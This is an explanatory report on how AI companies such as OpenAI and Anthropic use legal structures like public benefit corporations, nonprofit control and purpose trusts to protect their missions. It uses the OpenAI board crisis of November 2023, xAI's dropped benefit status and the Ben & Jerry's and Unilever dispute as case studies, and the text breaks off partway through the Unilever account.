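# Corporate governance and mission risk in AI companies: limits on shareholders compared with limits on employees, suppliers and other stakeholders

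## Shareholders, stakeholders and the legal tools

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determine who runs a company, in whose interest, and who can overrule or replace them. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several leading developers say they have a purpose other than profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say their work should benefit humanity, and both adopted unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that promise. Mission risk is the risk that such a company abandons or weakens its stated public purpose.

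Most of these structures weaken shareholders, on the theory that people who want a return on their money will push the company towards profit and away from caution. But a company also depends on its other stakeholders (employees, suppliers, customers, governments and anyone else it needs or affects), and they can push it too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the possibility that the AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by restricting shareholders but not other stakeholders.

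### How shareholders press a company

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote for each share. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Its directors owe shareholders fiduciary duties, the obligations that the law places on people who manage what belongs to others. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to favour their own interests. State law governs nearly all of this. A company may incorporate in any state, regardless of where its offices are, and most large companies choose Delaware.

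Voting is shareholders' most direct tool, since they can replace a board they dislike. An activist investor, often a hedge fund, will buy a modest stake and then campaign for other shareholders' votes. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks this pressure has grown. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, describes large investment institutions that push managers to "deliver stockholder returns right now or face replacement". The people whose savings these institutions hold may want something different, because they also work, pay taxes and live near factories.

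Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues merely because they think the board gave up too much profit will normally lose if the directors can give some business reason for their decision. The rule can protect a board that forgoes a profitable but dangerous product as well as one that drops its safety commitments to sell it.

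Shareholders can also sell their shares. In a takeover, a bidder makes a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares at a stated price), buys a majority and installs its own board. Investors can also refuse to invest more. This matters most at a young company that spends more than it earns, because an investor can influence the company without voting or suing, by staying out of the next funding round or joining only on new terms.

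### What everyone else can do

Employees, suppliers and customers do not elect the directors of a typical American company, and they rarely have legal standing to sue over how the directors run it. Their power comes from the company's need for their work, supplies and purchases.

- Employees can leave, or threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after the board dismissed the chief executive.
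- Suppliers can withhold what they supply. For an AI developer the scarce supply is computing capacity, and sometimes a rival controls it: according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), Anthropic had a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for computing from SpaceX, the rocket company that had acquired Musk's own AI laboratory, xAI.
- Customers can cancel contracts or take their next one elsewhere.
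- Governments can use state power. They can sue, refuse an approval, write new rules, or act as a very large customer and cancel.

Most groups on this list can make an exit threat, which means pressing the company by threatening to withdraw their labour, computing capacity or business. Competitors can't, because the company doesn't need to deal with them. They apply pressure by offering something cheaper or sooner, and a cautious company must then decide whether its caution achieves anything if the rival does the harm anyway.

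### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave the standard account of how market pressure weakens a company's social commitments, which they called amoral drift. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) responds to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales reply that profit often can't be separated from the harm done in earning it. For example, a shareholder worried about mass shootings gains more if a shop never sells high-capacity magazines than if it sells them and the shareholder spends the dividend on gun control.

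Their model starts from a fairly generous view of shareholders. A founder sells a company to the public, and a new board must choose between a clean action and a dirty one. The dirty action earns more but damages outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight, λ, which runs from 0 for someone who cares only about money to 1 for someone who counts the harm in full. The weight applies only when the shareholder feels responsible for the choice. A shareholder who votes as though the vote will decide the matter prefers clean when

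profit (clean) > profit (dirty) − λ × damage.

In Hart and Zingales's example, the clean option earns $100 and does no damage, while the dirty option earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The clean option is better for society, with a net value of $100 compared with $90. A shareholder votes for it if λ is above 5/6, which requires a fairly strong conscience but not an exceptional one. If most shareholders meet that threshold, a vote keeps the company clean. Problems arise when shareholders face the same choice through an offer to buy their shares.

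1. The market expects the board to choose clean, so the company trades at its clean value.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers more than the clean value and less than the dirty value. The bidder also announces that, after winning a majority, it will force out the remaining holders at a lower price, a step called a freeze-out.
3. Each small shareholder works out that selling pays either way. If the bid fails, the seller keeps the premium and can buy the shares back at the old price. If it succeeds, the seller gets more than the people whom the bidder freezes out.
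4. Conscience does not interfere, because no single holder's decision settles the result and so nobody feels responsible for it.
5. Directors who want to keep their seats see all this coming and choose dirty before a bidder appears.

In an invented example of the fourth step, a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price and plans to run the company harmfully. A holder of one share would give up $500 to prevent this if they knew their choice would decide the outcome, so they would refuse the offer. If the chance of being decisive is only 1 percent, they would give up just $5, which is less than the $10 gain, so they sell. They would refuse only if the chance were above 2 percent, and in a company with millions of shares it is far lower. A large majority of owners can therefore sell the company to a bidder whose plans they would have voted down.

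There is no equally strong incentive in the other direction. A conscientious buyer who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay its owners $150 for something that would then earn $100. Hart and Zingales assume that the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from preventing the harm, so the purchase is a $50 loss. They admit that this result depends on the moral psychology they assume. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule of acting only on principles that everyone could adopt would consider the harm even if their own decision didn't affect the outcome, and might refuse to sell. But Hart and Zingales point out that such people would also never sell an overpriced car or shirk at work, and that assuming people behave this way would mean discarding most of economics.

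This now happens less than the model suggests, by its inventors' own account. Delaware courts have made it very hard to freeze out the last shareholders at a much lower price. Most boards can also adopt a poison pill, which makes a large stake ruinously expensive for a bidder the board has not approved. This in effect forces the bidder to win a vote, as activists must too. Hart and Zingales think that what remains is mostly a mistaken belief among directors and fund managers that the law obliges them to maximise share value. Their example is Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and cited a duty to shareholders under Delaware law. In their view, no such duty compelled the increase, since concern for the company's reputation would have been reason enough to refuse. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure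 on environmental and social questions, some of it at the expense of market value.

The fit with AI companies is even looser. For most of their history, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded stock, so the classic bidder had no public shares to buy. The 2017 model also gives employees no leverage, such as the ability to threaten to leave and take much of the company's value with them. They appear mainly as victims, in an example borrowed from the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, where a hostile bidder takes control and breaks the old management's unwritten promises to its workers.

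### Tools aimed at shareholders

Hart and Zingales describe the options for a founder who wants the company to stay clean. The founder can write the mission into the charter, stagger the board so that only some directors face election each year, keep stock with extra votes, or install like-minded directors who choose their own successors. These options mostly move power from shareholders to someone else, though Hart and Zingales also suggest that companies put policy questions to a shareholder vote. The AI companies drew on the same ideas.

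The mildest tool is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit. Section 362 of title 8 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines the PBC and requires it to name at least one specific benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter. Section 365 gives directors the duty to balance but weakens it considerably. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. Under a standard close to the business judgment rule, a balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is "informed and disinterested" and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

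Under Section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. For a private AI developer worth $100 billion, 2 percent is $2 billion of stock, but if the same company were listed, $2 million would be enough. Those who can sue are still investors, and investors seldom sue a company for giving too much weight to profit. The company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it only has to give the report to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

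PBC status therefore affects one of the shareholders' powers, the ability to sue, by giving directors a defence against an investor who accuses them of excessive caution. Some scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* consider even that defence nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most such decisions in an ordinary corporation. Shareholders still elect the board, sell to bidders and choose whether to invest. Hart and Zingales also expressed doubts in 2017, arguing that if it is hard to sue a board for failing to maximise value, it should be harder to sue one for straying from a mission statement.

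Unequal voting stock does more, since it changes who wins board elections. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes at 84.3 percent before the offering, because he held 93.3 percent of the Class B stock and 12.2 percent of the Class A. Non-voting stock goes further and gives its holder a full financial claim but no vote, except where the law requires one. With either kind of stock in place, no outsider can take over the company or remove the board against the controller's wishes, so the mission's safety depends on the controller's commitment to it.

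Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit corporation with no shareholders controls a business that may have investors of its own. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes. European companies have long used versions of this structure, such as the Carlsberg Foundation's block of shares in the brewer. OpenAI also uses one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reported that the nonprofit would keep overseeing the business after it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), with an initial stake worth roughly $130 billion. Typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Nonprofit control therefore takes the final say from investors and gives a public official an enforcement role that Delaware's PBC law does not provide.

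In an ordinary trust, a settlor gives property to trustees, who manage it for named beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust, the least familiar of the tools, has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries. If it holds stock with the right to elect directors, people with no stake in the profits can choose the board, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the settlor must name someone to enforce the trust, or a court will. The choice of enforcer matters because someone with money in the company has little reason to sue trustees for giving too much weight to profit.

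A mission guardian is a director or trustee whom investors do not choose and who can put the mission above investors' returns. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find only one use of self-appointed guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic, at Ben & Jerry's. They worry that this arrangement creates a conflict, because the company raises money from people who want profit and then lets others decide how much profit to give up. Hart and Zingales saw a more ordinary problem, which is that a board nobody can remove can also protect incompetent managers. That does less harm at a charitable foundation than at a business with competitors.

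### How xAI left its benefit corporation status

xAI's history shows what the benefit form still allows. The company was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's near equivalent of a PBC, and The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted its purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". By 9 May 2024 it had given up the status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays CNBC's reporting from state records, places the change during Musk's litigation with OpenAI. Few people noticed. A year later Musk's own lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, still listed it as one in an index of AI companies.

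On paper, benefit corporation status is harder to drop in Nevada than in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required", but the present section of that number deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. A Delaware PBC can therefore now drop the form as it would make most other charter changes, with the approval of the board and a majority of the voting stock. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires two-thirds of every class of stock, including stock that normally has no vote. If xAI followed the statute, at least two-thirds of each class agreed, so its outside investors were not overridden.

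A supermajority rule protects a large minority of shareholders from the rest, but it does not protect people outside the company when the founder wants to give up benefit corporation status and the investors don't object. Under Nevada's benefit corporation chapter, shareholders who oppose a company's becoming a benefit corporation can make it buy their shares at market value, but the section on giving up the status contains no such right. Nevada has since given controlling shareholders further protection. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), new legislation provides that a controller's use of voting power does not in itself breach a fiduciary duty.

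The duty to report was no more effective. Nevada requires an annual benefit report, measured against an outside standard and posted on the company's website, but does not require an outside audit. According to MediaPost, xAI delivered no reports. If the company's fiscal year matched the calendar year, its first report was due around the end of April 2024, days before its benefit status ended. Failure to report is a ground for suing, but the Nevada Revised Statutes limit such suits to the company itself, a director, a holder of 2 percent of a class of stock, a holder of 5 percent of a parent company, and anyone else authorised by the company's articles or bylaws. According to the Future of Life Institute index, Nevada's attorney general has an independent power to sue a company that drifts from its mission, but the attorney general is not on the chapter's list. Unless xAI had authorised someone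 else, only the company, its directors and investors above those thresholds could sue.

About a month after the change, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, later sued it over alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act. It would be a mistake to blame the loss of its benefit corporation status, despite the suggestive timing. Nevada requires benefit corporations to consider the environment but not to put it first, so xAI could easily have installed the turbines anyway.

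### Superstakeholders

xAI's owners changed the company through ordinary shareholder votes, without needing to threaten it. The harder cases involve people who can put pressure on a company without votes. A superstakeholder is an employee or supplier who is hard to replace and also holds a large stake in the company's future profits. Such a person has the same reason as a shareholder to want more profit, and can also quit or cut off supply.

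AI companies almost routinely produce superstakeholders because they recruit from a small pool of researchers by offering equity (stock or rights to future profits) instead of cash, and because the technology firms that supply their computing also invest in them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes OpenAI's reversal of November 2023 to superstakeholders. They may not always press for profit, however, and the older tools may still work against them. Analysis of each case, from OpenAI's reversal to Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026, needs to establish who pressed the company, how they did so, and whether the tool in place applied to that form of pressure.

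## OpenAI, November 2023: staff and Microsoft overrule the board

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had almost no legal power over the directors who controlled it. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The pressure on them came mainly from employees and from Microsoft, which was both OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing power. No shareholder vote or lawsuit brought about the reversal.

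### No shareholders at the top

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors chose their own successors. By 2019 it needed more money than donations supplied, so it created a for-profit subsidiary, moved staff there and sold investors claims on future profits, which employees also received. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation.

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". One subsidiary's partnership agreement required it "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits", where exempt purposes are the charitable aims that qualify the nonprofit for tax exemption. OpenAI also promised that investors would not profit from licences to artificial general intelligence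 (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The cap restrained very little. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a 2019 email that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the email among court exhibits. Microsoft's later terms were tighter but still generous. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, about seven times the investment, with the target rising 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to meet everyone's targets before the remaining profits went to the nonprofit, so the cap gave nobody a reason to want less profit in the meantime.

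Microsoft had no seat on the board. Because it had supplied 85 percent of the partners' capital, it could veto on its own what the 2019 agreement called "Major Decisions", such as mergers and changes of structure. But the directors did not consult it before they replaced the chief executive.

### Five days

The six-member board consisted of three people who worked at OpenAI (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after a run of departures. At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most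 or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. At noon in California on Friday 17 November, they told him and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, who was head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Murati became interim chief executive. She had given Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes' notice of the dismissal. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit.

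Sutskever said the directors spent part of the weekend of 18–19 November discussing a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was unsure which side had proposed it, and it soon failed because of practical obstacles. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could hire Altman and anyone who followed him.

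**Sunday 19 November.** Investors caught off guard by the dismissal raced to reinstate Altman, according to Mollman (2023). The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. Otherwise, the signatories wrote, they "may choose to" leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary. An early copy obtained by FOX Business had more than 500 names, out of roughly 770 employees (*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). The Decoder (2023) reported 650 and then 730 signatures, and AIChief, a website that covers the industry, gives a final figure above 750.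 Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman negotiated his return while texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on the next board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. The parties settled on Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman got his job back but did not regain his board seat until 2024.

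### What the directors thought they were doing

The directors objected more to Altman's dishonesty, as they saw it, than to any particular dangerous product. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior executives had brought their own concerns to the board. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site, quoted her as having "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, board members were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

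Toner connected these complaints to the mission. That December, she told *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors had dismissed Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve its purpose. This argument is reasonable, because part-time directors learn what a laboratory is doing largely from its chief executive, and nonprofit control is worth little if they cannot believe what they are told.

Their successors disputed the link to safety. Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in May 2024, citing a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The reviewers found that trust had broken down and concluded that worries about product safety or security did not cause the dismissal. The former directors had also put trust at the centre, so this contradicts them less than it appears to. At the trial, Taylor testified that the mission was "still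 front-and-center". Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, although Altman had proposed both of them after discussing them with Microsoft.

Fried and Reiter fault the old directors for doing too much, since they nearly destroyed the company and ended up with less influence over it than before.

### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to how OpenAI paid for labor and computing. It paid researchers in equity because a young company cannot match the cash they could earn elsewhere, and banks will not lend it the difference. It made a partly similar deal with Microsoft, which provided computing as well as money in return for a share of profits. The founders had taken power away from investors, but these deals gave the same profit motive to employees and a supplier, who could stop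 the company from operating.

Equity also makes people tolerate more risk. An employee who receives only a salary gains little if the company doubles its profits and may lose their job if it fails, so a cautious employer suits them. An employee with equity gains much more if the company does well. Fear of unemployment would normally restrain them somewhat, but AI developers could find new work almost immediately. Similarly, a supplier with a profit share has more reason to accept risk than one paid only for what it supplies.

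Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to close in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Some investors were considering valuing their holdings at zero.

A hypothetical employee has equity worth $10 million at the Thrive price. Of this, $4 million has vested, so the employee owns it outright. The remaining $6 million vests only if the employee stays for several more years. In this simplified example, the employee can sell all the vested equity in the Thrive deal, and Microsoft replaces only the unvested part.

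| Outcome | Vested equity | Unvested equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share sale proceeds | $4 million in cash | $6 million in OpenAI equity, which may grow | $10 million |
| The company collapses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The staff move to Microsoft | Nothing, since OpenAI is now an empty shell | $6 million from Microsoft | $6 million |

Suppose the employee thinks that if the staff do nothing, Altman has a 20 percent chance of returning and the company otherwise collapses. The equity is then worth $2 million on average. If the staff threaten to leave together, the employee sees a 70 percent chance that the board gives in and a 30 percent chance that the staff move to Microsoft. The average rises to 0.7 × $10 million + 0.3 × $6 million, or $8.8 million. The threat is therefore worth $6.8 million to this employee, but almost nothing to a colleague with the same salary and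 no equity.

The stake in the example is reasonable. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though founders and senior researchers presumably held far more than recent hires. The first row of the table also understates what employees could gain by staying. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion by May 2026, so $6 million of equity kept since 2023 could have grown nearly tenfold, before accounting for dilution from shares issued since then.

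### How Microsoft made the threat believable

Equity usually makes it harder to leave. Our invented employee would forfeit $6 million by resigning, and a board might reasonably expect most such people to stay despite their objections. Microsoft's offer removed much of that cost. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat of a mass departure and gave Altman more leverage. It also "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission. They had no legal duty to give way, but if they had refused, they might have kept control of the nonprofit while its researchers did the same work under Altman at Microsoft, where no mission guardian could have overruled him.

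Few other employers could have made that offer. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that OpenAI used, so the researchers could have carried on roughly where they had stopped. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. There is no sign that Microsoft threatened to do this, and Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, publicly affirmed the partnership on the Sunday of the crisis. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was a greater threat to the board than its position as a supplier.

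The evidence for a financial motive is stronger for Microsoft than for the staff. Nadella testified that his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders, and he had a $13 billion investment to protect. In his deposition he called hiring the team "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than watching it go to competitors. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). At the time, however, people familiar with Microsoft's thinking told reporters that the existing board would have to resign, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

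Nadella also played down the texts about new directors, pointing out that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Still, Microsoft was helping to choose the people who would oversee its investment, with no formal right to do so. GeekWire reported that when Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with the "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

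### Other reasons to sign

Employees and Microsoft clearly had the power to overrule the board, as the superstakeholder argument claims. The argument's other claim, that employees used this power because of their equity, is much less certain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own reading of the events as speculation.

Loyalty to Altman helps explain why Brockman, Pachocki and the others resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and when leaving looked likely to cost them money. It is a poor explanation for the most prominent signatures on the staff letter, those of Murati and Sutskever. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman, and testified in 2026 that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her. Sutskever had written the case for dismissal. McCauley testified to reports that Altman and Brockman were campaigning, phoning employees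 and telling them of "an evil coup". According to Wccftech, a technology site that relayed interviews by *Business Insider*, a former employee later called the move to Microsoft a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign. The last hundred signatures, added after most of the staff had signed publicly, are therefore weak evidence of what those employees wanted.

The board's poor communication probably did more damage. Staff got one sentence of explanation and had three chief executives in three days. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors still did not give their reasons. They had not been careful before the firing either. Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman got to tell his side, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the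 trial for The Verge. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's word without checking it with the colleagues she mentioned, and said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

A board that answered to shareholders might have been less surprised by the reaction, because shareholders complain early and loudly. The structure that protected OpenAI's directors from investors may also have left them badly informed about what others would tolerate. The employees need not have acted out of greed. In their letter, they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", which is roughly what people would write if they had seen only the public statement and the chaos that followed.

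Some signatories feared that OpenAI would cease to exist. Sutskever, whose vote had helped to start the crisis, told the court that he supported Altman's return because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra. In his deposition he denied worrying about his equity that weekend. His account of his own motives may not be reliable, and his stake was worth around $7 billion by May 2026, according to CTech. But he had already risked that stake by voting to dismiss Altman.

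Rosie Campbell's testimony suggests that not everyone who signed the letter did so for profit. Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to an account of the trial on SarkariForms. She was threatening to leave in order to protect OpenAI's mission as she understood it.

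During the crisis, executives and directors argued about whether destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Someone with no equity could have taken either side. As Sutskever remembered the meeting, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, and Toner answered that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity might in some circumstances do the most good by closing. Sutskever agreed that extreme cases could justify it but thought this was definitely not one of them.

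### Would salaried staff have behaved differently?

An employee with $10 million in OpenAI equity, one who believed in the mission, and one who simply liked working there would all have had reason to sign the letter. Distinguishing these motives would require OpenAI's own records of who signed, in what order, and how much equity each person had hoped to sell to Thrive. If money was the main motive, people with large pending sales should have signed early, while colleagues with little equity held back. The total number of signatures isn't enough to test this, because about 97 percent of the staff signed, leaving very few people to compare them with.

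Private messages from that weekend would help show why employees backed Altman, particularly any in which they discussed the share sale before they discussed him. An offer from Thrive to complete the purchase under Shear would have been a better test. If employees had still insisted on Altman, the sale could not have been their main reason. If the directors had released Sutskever's memo on the Monday morning and employees had stopped signing the letter, the board's poor communication would look like the cause of the revolt.

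Some evidence indicates that money mattered to staff. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (DailyAI, 2023) relayed reports that staff disliked the idea of joining Microsoft partly because they might lose money. This suggests employees had thought about their equity, though it doesn't show that they would have accepted the board's decision if they had held none.

Staff paid only in cash would probably have wanted Altman back too. According to the superstakeholder argument, salaried employees favour stability, and by the Monday reinstating Altman was the most stable option available. They would also have had no unvested equity to lose by resigning, so their threat to do so might have been credible even without Microsoft's help. But they would not have had millions of dollars each as a reason to make it. On this reading, most of the people who were angry or frightened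 would still have signed the letter, but the share of staff signing would have fallen some way short of 97 percent.

Employees' equity should matter more in a dispute where caution does not endanger the company. Suppose the directors had kept Altman but ordered him to hold back a profitable model for a year, while the company had enough money to pay everyone. Researchers paid only a salary could have accepted the delay without losing money, but those waiting to sell $4 million of stock would have had a reason to fight it.

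## Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025: directors the owner could not replace

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, is the only company known to have had self-appointed mission guardians before OpenAI. Fried and Reiter use it to judge AI companies because they can find almost no other comparable company. They looked for companies with outside investors, mission guardians and a purpose that was always likely to cost the investors money, and found only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The engineering group Bosch, the browser maker Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia have controllers with a mission, but no outside investors to override. The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but their controlling bodies want profits too.

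### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. After it went public in 1984, they kept control through stock with extra votes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company. Unilever accepted an unusual division of powers to get the deal.

Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the contracts did not expressly give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, who controlled the staff. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and could be removed only if a majority of them asked for it.

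These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that most of the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. They also directed the company's charitable giving, and by 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year. The mission had eleven listed priorities, including sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone used on dairy cows. It could evolve, but only in keeping with the company's "historical social mission", which the articles of incorporation described as progressive and nonpartisan.

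A licence to sell ice cream abroad is both an operational matter and a use of the brand, so Unilever and the directors could each claim authority over it. For about two decades, though, they kept their disputes private. The directors released flavours in support of progressive causes and sometimes influenced how the business was run. By their account, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, they objected on behalf of the social mission and Unilever kept it open. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

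### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His licence also covered land that Israel has controlled since 1967, and around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end sales there. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, who also ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. A new version of the licence covered only the State of Israel, but Zinger kept selling in the territories. According to Fried and Reiter, he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. Ending sales in the territories therefore probably meant ending them in Israel as well.

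On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted the promise included and told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

Unilever had opposed the decision but faced most of the outside pressure, because it was the larger target and had investors and other brands to protect.

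- Zinger sued both companies for breach of contract.
- Opponents of the decision boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever in return.
- More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the company's market value, so that sale was more embarrassing than expensive.
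- Israel's competition regulator had attached conditions to the purchase in 2000. In 2022 it told Unilever that the directors' decision appeared to breach them.
- Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

None of these people could dismiss the independent directors, and neither could Unilever. But Unilever could use the powers it had kept.

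### What the owner did

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, until then a licensee, by selling him the rights to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The sale included the Hebrew trademarks but not the English ones. The contracts let the directors block the chief executive's use of the trademark, but this time Unilever made the transfer itself. The directors called the sale a breach of the 2000 agreements and sued the following week, after it had closed.

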